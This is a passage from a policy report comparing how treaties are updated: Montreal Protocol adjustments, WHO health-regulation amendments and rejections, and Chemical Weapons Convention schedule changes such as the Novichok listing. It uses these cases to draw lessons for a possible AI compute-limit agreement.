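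3. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If that fails, they can vote "as a last resort". An adjustment needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
5. The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies all parties of the decision.
6. Six months after that notice, the adjustment binds every party, unless the decision itself sets a different date.

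The article does not require a new assessment for each adjustment, so the first step need not make an update take longer. It also sets no minimum for the final wait, so the parties could write an earlier date into their decision. The six months' notice before the meeting would then be the only fixed period.

Under the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large consumers could together block an adjustment. An amendment adopted in London in 1990 replaced this requirement with the two separate majorities.

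The separate majorities mainly protect the smaller group. If 150 parties vote, 100 of them developing countries, an adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from developed ones. Twenty-five developed countries, a sixth of all parties voting, could therefore block it. But each party's vote counts equally, however much of a chemical it uses, so the largest consumers lost influence under the new rule.

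Because the new voting rule was an amendment, it applied only to parties that ratified it. By 31 July 1993 only 65 had done so, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The parties that met in Copenhagen in November 1992 were therefore technically working under two voting rules. This would have mattered only in a vote, and no adjustment is known to have gone to one.

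### How far the first adjustments went

The original Protocol required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the late 1990s, but only to freeze their consumption of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. The parties tightened both schedules in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992.

| Consumption limit for developed countries, as a share of the 1986 level | Original text, 1987 | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
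|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| Halons | 100% from early 1992 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 | Zero from 1994 |

In just over five years, the parties went from planning to halve CFCs to planning to end them, except for uses they agreed were essential. The first adjustment, adopted in London and reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), already committed them to review the CFC schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up.

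Adjustments can also loosen the rules. The most recent one, adopted in Quito in 2018, allowed continued use of small amounts of certain chemicals to service fire-protection equipment, make rocket engines and treat burns.

### Adjustments and amendments from the same meetings

Article 2(9) covers only "controlled substances", meaning chemicals already listed in the Protocol's annexes. Under Article 2(10), adding a chemical to the list requires an amendment, and therefore ratification. The 1987 text was less clear. It referred to the ordinary amendment procedure, but added that a decision to list a chemical would become effective once two thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The London Amendment removed the sentence containing this two-thirds rule.

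At four meetings, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment, so the political conditions were the same for both. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the dates.

| Meeting | Adoption | Adjustments bind all parties | Amendment enters into force for parties that ratified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 (8 months) | 10 August 1992 (25 months) |
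| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 23 September 1993 (10 months) | 14 June 1994 (19 months) |
| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 4 June 1998 (9 months) | 10 November 1999 (26 months) |
| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | 28 July 2000 (8 months) | 25 February 2002 (27 months) |

The adjustments took effect between 9 and 19 months sooner than the amendments. The gap was smallest at Copenhagen, but it still allowed the ban on halons to start on time. The ban began on 1 January 1994, about three months after the adjustment became binding. If it had been part of the amendment, it would have bound nobody until June, more than five months late.

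These dates understate the gap, because an amendment can enter into force with very few parties. The Copenhagen Amendment needed only 20 ratifications. Canada deposited the twentieth on 16 March 1994, according to the list in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, and the amendment entered into force 90 days later, binding exactly 20 parties. India and China joined in 2003, and Russia in December 2005, thirteen years after the Copenhagen meeting.

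The parties have repeatedly tried to speed up ratification. The Ozone Secretariat lists decisions on the subject from 31 of the 35 annual meetings between 1991 and 2025. All 197 parties had ratified the first four amendments by 2014.

### The 1995 adjustment in full

The parties adopted a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995. Readers can follow the process from start to finish in the depositary's notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995).

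| Step | Date | Time since notice |
|---|---|---|
| Last day for sending out proposals | 5 June 1995 | 0 |
| Meeting opens | 5 December 1995 | 6 months |
| Parties adopt the adjustments | 7 December 1995 | 6 months |
| Depositary notifies the parties | 5 February 1996 | 8 months |
| Adjustments become binding | 5 August 1996 | 14 months |

The depositary took 60 of the 242 days between adoption and the binding date. Article 2(9) requires the depositary to send the notice "forthwith", but this has taken from six weeks (after the Quito meeting) to about four months (after Copenhagen). The depositary has to circulate the text in six languages, which probably accounts for part of the delay. Parties can avoid the delay by setting a calendar date in the decision.

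The fourteen-month figure is for a proposal that arrives just in time. The parties meet once a year, so a proposal sent a day late would normally wait for the next meeting, making the update time about 26 months. A third of the parties can call an extraordinary meeting, though organising one also takes time.

The most important change in 1995 was to the limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting. Previously, developed countries only had to freeze their consumption at the 1991 level. The 1995 adjustment required them to cut it by a quarter from 2001 and by half from 2005, and end it in 2010. In 1997 the parties brought the first cut forward to 1999 and the phase-out to 2005.

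In the 1995 package, the parties lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential, a measure of its power to destroy ozone, from 0.7 to 0.6, and gave this change its own date, 1 January 1997. The change did not affect how much methyl bromide a country could use. The Protocol multiplies tonnes by this figure for both current use and the 1991 baseline, and methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group, so the figure cancels out.

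The depositary stated that the adjustments would enter into force "for all Parties", but an adjustment cannot make up for a missing ratification of the amendment that listed the chemical. The Copenhagen Amendment had added methyl bromide to the list, so it was not a controlled substance for a party that had not ratified that amendment. Such a party presumably had no limit to adjust. If so, the 1995 and 1997 schedules for methyl bromide did not bind China until 2003.

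### The HCFC tightening of 2007

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners because they do less damage to the ozone layer. The Copenhagen Amendment made them controlled substances. Under the schedule adopted in 1995, developing countries had to freeze their consumption at the 2015 level from 2016 and end it by 2040. This gave them 20 years to increase their consumption, and the more they consumed in 2015, the higher their limit would be from 2016.

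In September 2007 the parties adjusted the schedule to require developing countries to freeze HCFCs in 2013, at their average level for 2009 and 2010, and cut them by 10% by 2015. The parties also moved the general phase-out date from 2040 to 2030, with an exception for servicing existing equipment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* records that the adjustment entered into force in 2008. China, India and Russia had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment by 2007, so the new consumption limits applied to them too.

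Agreeing on tighter HCFC controls took far longer than making them binding. At the Vienna meeting in 1995, 24 countries, including Germany, Mexico and the United Kingdom, called for stronger controls on both developed and developing countries. In 1997 a group of 33 parties complained of "the absence of any results on HCFCs". The parties could have used Article 2(9) at any point to make a tighter schedule binding in 14 months, but its supporters did not have enough votes. They waited 12 years from their first declaration, and a faster procedure would have saved them very little of that time.

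### Why HFCs needed the Kigali Amendment

As companies gave up HCFCs, many turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs do almost no harm to the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Although the same companies made HFCs for the same kinds of equipment, HFCs were not on the Protocol's list, so the parties had to amend the treaty to limit them and could not use an adjustment.

After six years of formal discussions, the parties agreed in Dubai in 2015 to work towards an amendment, which they adopted in Kigali on 15 October 2016. It required at least 20 ratifications and could not enter into force before 1 January 2019. The parties reached the required number on 17 November 2017, according to the United Nations' depositary notice *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017). The amendment entered into force on the earliest possible date,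 more than 26 months after adoption. Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the update time was nearly 33 months, compared with 14 for the 1995 adjustment.

The parties had chosen the date themselves and had enough ratifications more than a year early, so slow ratification did not cause that delay. It did limit how many states the amendment bound. The number of ratifications passed 100 only in 2020 and had reached 173 by July 2026, out of 198 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The amendment binds Madagascar, the 174th, from 8 November 2026, ten years after the Kigali meeting, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026).

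Negotiation took up most of the decade between the first discussions and the amendment's entry into force. If HFCs had already been on the list of controlled substances, governments would still have had to agree on who should cut them and when, but an adjustment would have bound all the parties at once, including the 24 that have still not ratified the amendment. Now that HFCs are listed, the parties that have ratified can tighten their HFC limits under Article 2(9).

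### Why states accepted majority decisions

The United States and Russia tend to belong to treaties with vetoes, yet both are parties to the Montreal Protocol. Several features of the Protocol made its voting rule easier to accept.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals already listed in the Protocol, which limits what a government risks when it ratifies. Other parties can bring forward its deadline for phasing out a listed chemical, but they cannot add another chemical to its obligations without its consent. The Protocol's stated aim has always been to eliminate ozone-depleting substances, so an adjustment mostly affects how soon that happens.

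Three expert panels advise the parties and narrow the disagreements before the parties meet to decide. The panels cover science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, and they published their first reports in 1989, in time for the London meeting. The technology panel is probably the most useful for a government deciding how to vote, because it assesses whether companies can replace a chemical and what this would cost.

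States also accept an early deadline more readily if their companies have something else to sell or use. By 1995 supporters of faster HCFC cuts could argue that alternatives were commercially available for almost every use. Farmers had fewer good replacements for methyl bromide, and the parties had much more trouble enforcing its phase-out. The parties had to grant exemptions every year, and when they could not agree on them in November 2003, they had to call an extraordinary meeting.

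At the London meeting in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for switching to other chemicals. It began operating in 1991. The same meeting adopted the voting rule that lets a majority of developing countries block an adjustment, so they can refuse limits that come without financial help. Donor countries refill the fund every three years. In 2026, ahead of negotiations scheduled for November, the technology panel estimated how much the fund would need for 2027 to 2029, according to IISD.

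The Protocol allows no reservations, and staying outside it also restricted a country's trade. The original text banned imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined. From 1993, an exporting country could no longer subtract its exports to those countries from its recorded consumption, which discouraged its companies from supplying them. A government that lost a vote could leave after giving notice, but its companies would then lose suppliers and customers.

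It is hard to tell how much each of these features contributed, because they were all present together. The parties also decide by consensus in practice, so the voting rule has hardly been tested. In 1995 and 1997, countries that wanted faster cuts published declarations after the meetings instead of forcing a vote. They probably lacked a two-thirds majority, so this may not have been restraint. The possibility of a vote may still have encouraged opponents to compromise. But the record mainly shows that states will let a limit bind them without ratification when they have agreed to it, not that a large state would obey an adjustment it had voted against.

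### *NRDC v. EPA*

An American court case about methyl bromide exemptions tested the effect of the parties' later decisions in national law. Under the 1997 adjustment, developed countries had to end production and consumption of methyl bromide by 2005, except for amounts that the parties "decide to permit" for critical uses. The parties can therefore change the permitted amount each year by a decision, without an adjustment.

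The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005. At the extraordinary meeting in March 2004, the parties granted it 8,942 tonnes for 16 kinds of use. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced or imported, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also decided that each country should allow new production only where its stocks were insufficient.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule that allowed the full 7,659 tonnes. The agency made no further deduction for stocks, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the country's allocation for the year. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the rule violated the parties' decisions and therefore the Clean Air Act, which allows such exemptions only if they are consistent with the Protocol.

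The D.C. Circuit ruled against NRDC in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), holding that the decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that American courts could not enforce them. The judges called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree" because the Protocol left the details to later meetings and nothing in it made the results binding in domestic courts. They gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, they reasoned, nobody would think that American law had changed.

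The court also saw a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either given its law-making power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the Senate's consent. The court avoided this problem by treating the decisions as political commitments, which other governments could enforce by negotiation.

Cotter (2008) argues that the court's holding itself violates the separation of powers. Judge Harry Edwards concurred in the result but called the holding "precise and limited". He relied on the wording of the exemption clause and did not adopt the constitutional argument.

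### Does the reasoning reach adjustments?

The holding in NRDC v. EPA does not cover adjustments. Both parties accepted that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, and the court noted two legal differences. The Protocol lets its parties make adjustments without formal amendment and ratification, and Congress defined "the Montreal Protocol" in the Clean Air Act to include adjustments that the parties adopt. Neither provision covered the exemption decisions. Article 2(9) also expressly makes adjustments binding on all parties, so it is harder to describe them as an agreement to agree.

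The constitutional argument is harder to limit to the exemptions. Congress wrote that definition in 1990, so it accepted later adjustments before anyone knew what they would contain. A judge who worries about giving law-making power to an international meeting has at least as much reason to worry about this advance acceptance as about the exemptions. But Congress did act here, and the court stressed that Congress had not turned the agreements before it into law. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), a law-journal summary of the case, treats the constitutional remarks as dicta, which do not bind later courts. The court left open whether Congress can give adjustments automatic domestic effect.

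Even if an American court refused to enforce an adjustment, the United States would still be obligated to the other parties and would probably need a new statute to comply.

The United States has not relied on automatic effect alone. After the 1997 adjustment, Congress passed a provision requiring EPA to phase out methyl bromide on the Protocol's schedule. EPA also has to divide national limits among companies, which can lead to separate disputes. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit struck down part of a rule on HCFC allowances because it undid the effects of transfers that EPA had approved years earlier.

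The methyl bromide provision also bars EPA from setting a schedule stricter than the Protocol's as it stood on 21 October 1998. The statute thus refers to a single version of the treaty, unlike the British regulations that follow SOLAS "as amended". If the parties tightened the schedule again, the new limit would bind the United States internationally, but EPA could not impose it under that provision until Congress changed the date.

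## Health regulations that bind states unless they reject them

A government can refuse a change to the health regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, and remain a party to them. Under the Montreal Protocol, a government that will not accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty. To refuse a change to the health regulations, a government only has to write to WHO before a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the change binds it. A refusal does not stop the change from binding other states.

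### Articles 21 and 22 of the WHO constitution

Article 21 of WHO's constitution, reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), lets the World Health Assembly, WHO's highest decision-making body, adopt regulations on five subjects:

- quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease
- names for diseases, causes of death and public health practices
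- standards for diagnostic procedures
- the safety, purity and potency of medicines and similar products in international trade
- the advertising and labelling of those products

Under Article 22, regulations come into force for all members after WHO gives notice of their adoption, except those that reject them or enter a reservation within the period stated in the notice. A state can reject the whole change or use a reservation to opt out of part of it. WHO can also negotiate ordinary treaties under Article 19, but the South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries, points out that these need ratification.

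The main rules made under these articles are the International Health Regulations. The Assembly adopted their first version in 1951 and rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak. The regulations require states to monitor outbreaks, report those that might spread across borders, and maintain basic public health services.

Under MARPOL, a third of the parties can block a change for everyone by objecting, but no number of objections can do this under WHO's regulations. If 150 of the 197 parties rejected an amendment, it would still bind the other 47. Opponents therefore gain little by recruiting allies after the vote, and a few large states cannot veto a rule that the rest want. But nothing guarantees that enough states will take part for the rule to work.

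Other states have some control over reservations. If a third of them object to a reservation, WHO asks the state to withdraw it. If the state refuses, the Assembly can decide by majority vote that the reservation is incompatible with the purpose of the regulations. The amendment then does not bind that state until it withdraws the reservation. The other states can therefore prevent a state from accepting only part of an amendment, but they cannot force it to accept the whole.

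### The 2022 amendments

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of amendments to correct weaknesses that the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed. WHO sent the text to all parties on 20 January. When the Assembly met in May, members could agree only on changes to the deadlines for future amendments.

| | Old rule | Rule after the 2022 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the Assembly meets | 4 months | 4 months |
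| Time to reject or reserve, from WHO's notification | 18 months | 10 months |
| Time for other states to object to a reservation | 6 months | 3 months |
| Entry into force, from WHO's notification | 24 months | 12 months |
| Minimum update time | 28 months | 16 months |

The totals assume that the Assembly adopts the text at its first opportunity and that WHO notifies governments the same day.

The amendments that set the new deadlines had to go through the old procedure. WHO (2022) notified governments of them on 31 May 2022, three days after adoption, and gave governments until 1 December 2023 to reject them. The amendments took effect on 31 May 2024, just over 28 months after they were proposed, almost exactly the minimum time under the old procedure.

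Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the shorter deadlines. Iran gave no reason. The Netherlands wrote that it could not complete its constitutional procedure within the 18 months, and New Zealand wanted more time to consider. Slovakia objected to the deadlines themselves, because a much larger set of amendments was on its way and it thought some of the proposals would conflict with its constitution. All four therefore kept the old deadlines for later amendments.

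### The 2024 amendments

The Assembly had opened the regulations to wider revision in May 2022, and governments submitted more than 300 proposals. On 1 June 2024, one day after the shorter deadlines took effect, the Assembly adopted a much smaller package of amendments by consensus. The package created a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert that WHO's Director-General can declare. It also required each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and set up a committee on implementation and a mechanism to help countries find funding.

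WHO did not notify governments until 19 September. According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the Assembly had asked it to first make sure that the text matched in six languages. States had a month to comment, ten did so, and the whole step took 110 days.

| | 2022 amendments | 2024 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First proposals sent to all parties | 20 January 2022 | 20 January 2022 |
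| Adoption | 28 May 2022 | 1 June 2024 |
| WHO's notification | 31 May 2022 | 19 September 2024 |
| Last day to reject or reserve | 1 December 2023 | 19 July 2025 |
| Entry into force for most parties | 31 May 2024 | 19 September 2025 |
| Adoption to entry into force | 24 months | Over 15 months |
| First proposals to entry into force | 28 months | 44 months |

The second round took less time than the first to go from adoption to entry into force, but 16 months longer when counted from the first proposals. Negotiation took nearly two thirds of the 44 months, while the fixed period after notification took only 12 months. Many of the 300 proposals arrived after January 2022, so 44 months overstates how long those took. Counting from the start of the wider revision in May 2022 still gives almost 40 months.

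The shorter deadlines brought the package into effect in September 2025 instead of September 2026. But eight states, including France, Ireland and South Africa, used a clause that gives a state up to 12 more months to adjust its laws and administration. The amendments bind these states but might not be fully carried out there until September 2026.

The Pandemic Agreement, which governments negotiated over much of the same period, is an Article 19 treaty. The Assembly adopted it in May 2025, but states cannot sign or ratify it until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting benefits. WHO (2026) reported that members would consider the annex in May 2027 or at a special session in 2026. They were still negotiating in September, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). This comparison makes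 Article 22 look better than it should, because the delay so far has come from the unfinished text, and a rule that treats silence as acceptance would not have prevented it.

### The American rejection and ten others

The United States sent its rejection on 17 July 2025, two days before the deadline. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained it in a joint statement published by HHS, the US health department. They made several complaints:

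- The amendments expanded WHO's role in health emergencies and gave it undue influence over American policy.
- They did too little about WHO's exposure to political influence and censorship, above all from China.
- Vague terms such as "solidarity" might lead WHO to pursue political aims instead of effective action.
- New duties on public health information might stifle scientific debate.
- States would have to adopt digital health documents.
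- Governments had drafted the amendments without enough public input.

The statement added that the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving WHO.

The decision reversed American policy. The revision and the ten-month deadline that Kennedy and Rubio had to meet had both started with American proposals, but the presidency changed hands four months into the rejection period. A long rejection period gives parliaments time to act, but it also makes the government that agreed to a change more likely to be out of office before the change becomes binding.

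Ten other states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Argentina cited legal, institutional and budgetary implications, Israel mentioned only "current circumstances", and Italy gave no reason. The other seven wrote that they could not complete domestic approval in time. Several of them strongly supported the amendments. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes the amendments as "a historic result in global health policy".

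Two parties accepted the package with reservations. The Holy See's reservation concerned the funding mechanism and the settlement of disputes with WHO. Switzerland's concerned a requirement to be able to address misinformation, on which it said it would follow its own law and protect freedom of expression. Kennedy and Rubio had a similar worry about speech, which a reservation like Switzerland's would have addressed, but their wider objection to WHO's role would probably have required a full rejection.

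### Consent by silence and national sovereignty

The sovereignty objection concerns both what the amendments contain and how they become binding. The American government exaggerated the content. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the amended rules would give WHO "the ability to order global lockdowns". But the regulations define WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice" and recognise each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The new committee can only advise and assist, and the amended text still provides for non-digital health certificates. Kennedy and Rubio had a stronger case on public health information, since the regulations do oblige states to develop certain capacities, including the one Switzerland objected to.

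Critics of the procedure object that a state should not acquire obligations because its government did not respond to a notice. Defenders reply that each state agreed to the procedure by joining and can refuse any change. The American case supports them. The United States only had to send WHO a note rejecting the amendments. It did not have to give a reason, win a vote or ask permission.

The reply is weaker for parliaments, because normally only the government can exercise the right to refuse, as at the IMO. In the United Kingdom, officials reviewed the amendments during the ten months and the government then let them take effect, according to a ministerial answer published by the UK Parliament. A legislature has a say only if its country's constitution gives it one.

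The seven states that were waiting for domestic approval rejected the amendments for the time being, and can withdraw the rejection whenever they are ready. Withdrawal takes effect as soon as WHO receives it, unless the state adds a reservation. Brazil told WHO that, while Congress considered the text, its executive had already begun preparing to implement the changes where it had the power to do so. These states in effect replaced consent by silence with ratification, but did not delay the amendments for other countries.

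A longer deadline would have helped some of these states, but not all. The Netherlands still had the old 18-month deadline, which ran until March 2026, but it wrote in February 2025 that it would not be ready even by then. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments, while four rejected the 2022 ones. The shorter deadline cannot explain the whole difference, because the 2024 amendments were far more ambitious.

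The right to refuse also expires. WHO disregards a late rejection, whereas ICAO accepts notices of differences at any time. A state loses the choice if its ministry overlooks the letter or a new government takes office a week after the deadline. So the reply is convincing for a state with enough officials to read the amendments and a clear rule about who decides, but less so for a small state with neither. The number of silent states is therefore weak evidence of how many actually agreed.

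### Three versions in force at once

The regulations had 197 parties after Palestine joined in December 2025. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization* lists 184 for which the newest text was in force, nine that had the version with the 2022 deadlines but without the 2024 amendments, and four that had a version with neither. Germany is not among the nine, which suggests that it had withdrawn its rejection by then.

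A fourth version of the regulations was also possible. The 2024 amendments were due to take effect for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia in September 2026 unless those states rejected them by March. Any of the three that let the amendments take effect without withdrawing its earlier rejection would be bound by the new substantive rules but keep the old deadlines.

The differences matter most in an emergency. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, 13 of these parties will not have accepted this level of alert, and WHO will have to work out what it can expect of them. Membership of the new committee is also unclear. The text opens the committee to all parties, but a state that rejected the article creating it presumably cannot be a member.

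The United States is still legally bound by the older text to cooperate on outbreaks in basic ways, including by reporting potential international emergencies. It is not bound by the additions, and a mechanism for finding money is less useful when a rich country stays outside it. Even so, a country that improves its own disease surveillance benefits whether or not the United States takes part.

The same refusal would weaken a limit on training compute more, because a government may accept a lower limit only if its rivals do too. If an AI agreement lowered its limit under a rule like Article 22 and the United States rejected the change, China might then want to reject it as well.

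A timetable like that of the health regulations would give China almost no time to respond to a late American rejection. In 2025 the deadline was 19 July for every party except the four that had kept the old rules, and ten of the eleven rejections reached WHO in the last 16 days before it. A government with that deadline had two days to match the American decision. After that, it would have been bound by the new rule while its rival was not. A cautious government might therefore reject the change in advance, even if both governments would have preferred to accept it together. The drafters of an AI agreement could reduce this risk by giving the remaining parties a second, shorter period to reconsider after the first, which would add perhaps a month to the update time.

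## Changing the list of banned chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention

An approved change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals binds all 193 parties on the same day. Unlike under the health regulations, no party can opt out, so no government has to fear that a rival will reject the change at the last minute. One state's objection can delay a change by months but cannot block it.

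The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, and Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with a wider range of peaceful uses. When the parties first changed the schedules, between 2018 and 2020, the United States and Russia sponsored rival proposals.

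### Amendments and technical changes

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out two procedures for changing the treaty. Changing the main text requires an amendment. Only a special conference can adopt one, and it meets only if a third of the parties request it. As under the test-ban treaty, a single vote against an amendment defeats it, and an adopted amendment binds every party soon after all the states that voted for it have ratified it.

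A simplified procedure covers changes to the annexes that concern only "matters of an administrative or technical nature". Governments can easily disagree about what counts as technical, as they did over whether payments belong in MARPOL's Annex VI. The drafters largely avoided this argument for the schedules by requiring all changes to the Annex on Chemicals to go through the simplified procedure.

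The convention's drafters also excluded some annex rules from the simplified procedure, including those on challenge inspections, the short-notice inspections that one party can demand on another's territory. Any party can therefore veto a change to the rules on the most intrusive inspections, but not a change to the schedules. This division may help explain why the United States and Russia, which tend to belong to treaties with vetoes, accepted the simplified procedure.

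### The simplified procedure, step by step

1. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General of the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the Convention, who passes it on to all parties.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates how the change would affect the Convention and its implementation.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, on which 41 of the parties sit, recommends that the parties adopt or reject it.
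4. The parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final.
5. If even one party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has a vote, decides at its next session.
6. The Director-General notifies the parties of an approved change, which binds all of them 180 days later unless the Council or the Conference has chosen a different period.

The Director-General's 60 days fall within the Council's 90, so the whole process takes 360 days if the Council uses all of its 90 days, followed by 90 days for objections and a final wait of 180 days. The fixed periods under SOLAS and MARPOL are minimums, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention the first 90 days are a maximum, and the Council can recommend a shorter final wait. Only the objection period is fixed, so a change with universal support could in theory bind the parties in a little over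 three months.

Article XV does not require an objecting state to give a reason. The Conference normally meets once a year, so an objection just after one session could add almost a year to an update and bring the total to about two years. But the Conference can overrule the objector by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting. A party can also object to the Council's rejection of a proposal, which gives the proposal a second chance.

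### Salisbury and the rival proposals

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British authorities identified it as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. The United Kingdom accused Russia, which denied involvement. In June, two people in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

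The agent was not on any schedule. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to list them, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. The list was therefore incomplete from the day the Convention opened for signature in 1993, and a faster procedure for changing it would not have helped.

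*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the diplomacy that followed the attack. Guatemala was the first party to raise a possible change to the schedules, on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later, Russia itself suggested that the Director-General draft one. But only a party can start the procedure, and none did until the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October, more than seven months after the attack.

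The joint proposal covered two broad families of Novichoks. Kelle reports an estimate that they include about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting some variants. A broad definition makes it harder to evade the list by slightly altering a molecule, but Russia complained that it might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity.

Russia submitted its own proposal on 29 November, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The proposal contained five narrowly defined groups of chemicals. The first two covered only seven chemicals, all of which were also in the joint proposal. The fourth consisted of chemicals that the United States had researched as weapons during the Cold War.

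The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia "disassociated" itself from the decision, which put its disagreement on record without forcing a vote. McLeish notes in *Use of novichok agents* that no Council member had done this before. On 25 February the Council rejected the Russian package because members disagreed about whether the fifth group met the criteria for Schedule 1. The OPCW's staff had concluded that it did not. Canada's ambassador said that Russia had been shown a way to reach consensus but instead pressed for a decision it knew it would lose.

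On 9 April, five days before the deadline, Russia objected to the joint proposal. On the same day, Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal, so both proposals went to the Conference in November. Russia suggested merging them, but the sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. In September, Russia dropped the fifth group of chemicals from its proposal.

On 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus with a single stroke of the gavel. The formal proceedings took a few seconds and ended in applause, according to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), a report for a network of non-governmental groups.

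### Why it took 600 days

The Conference's decision, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), gives most of the dates of the joint proposal. The last two dates are in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

| Step | Timetable without an objection | Actual date | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director-General's evaluation | Day 60 | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
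| Council's recommendation | Day 90 | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Objection period | Ends on day 180 | Russia objects on 9 April 2019 | 175 |
| Conference's decision | Not needed | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
| Notification of approval | Day 180 | 10 December 2019 | 420 |
| Entry into force | Day 360 | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

If nobody had objected, the change would have become binding in October 2019, 240 days earlier than it did. Because of the objection, the parties waited 227 days from the end of the objection period for the Conference's decision. The Director-General then took another 13 days to send the notice.

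Russia probably could not have defeated the joint proposal. Later in the same session, the Conference voted 106 to 19, with 17 abstentions, to adopt a budget that Russia and China opposed (McLeish, *Chemical arms control and disarmament*). The budget concerned a different dispute, so the vote is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the sponsors could have won a two-thirds majority.

The delay gained Russia little in substance. Its four remaining groups entered Schedule 1, but the United Kingdom had already said in February that it had no substantive objection to the first two, and had accepted the staff's favourable view of the next two. If Russia had dropped the fifth group then, it could probably have had the rest listed sooner. The months of consultation did produce an agreement that both sides could accept without a vote, with Russia joining the consensus to list a class of weapons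 it has always denied developing.

The Conference's annual schedule lengthened the delay caused by the objection. A rule requiring the Conference to meet within 30 days of an objection could have shortened the process by about 200 days. The sponsors might then have had to outvote Russia, because Russia didn't drop the disputed group until September. An AI agreement modelled on Article XV, which some drafts cite, would need a similar deadline to keep a single objection from delaying a new limit until the next annual meeting.

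The Conference could also have shortened the 180-day wait but did not. Although the change needed no ratification, governments had to check whether their own laws covered the new chemicals. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) told them to make any changes to those laws through their own constitutional processes.

### What the listing changed

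Using a Novichok to poison someone was illegal before the listing. The Convention treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or research, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. According to the Annex, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They identify the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can routinely check.

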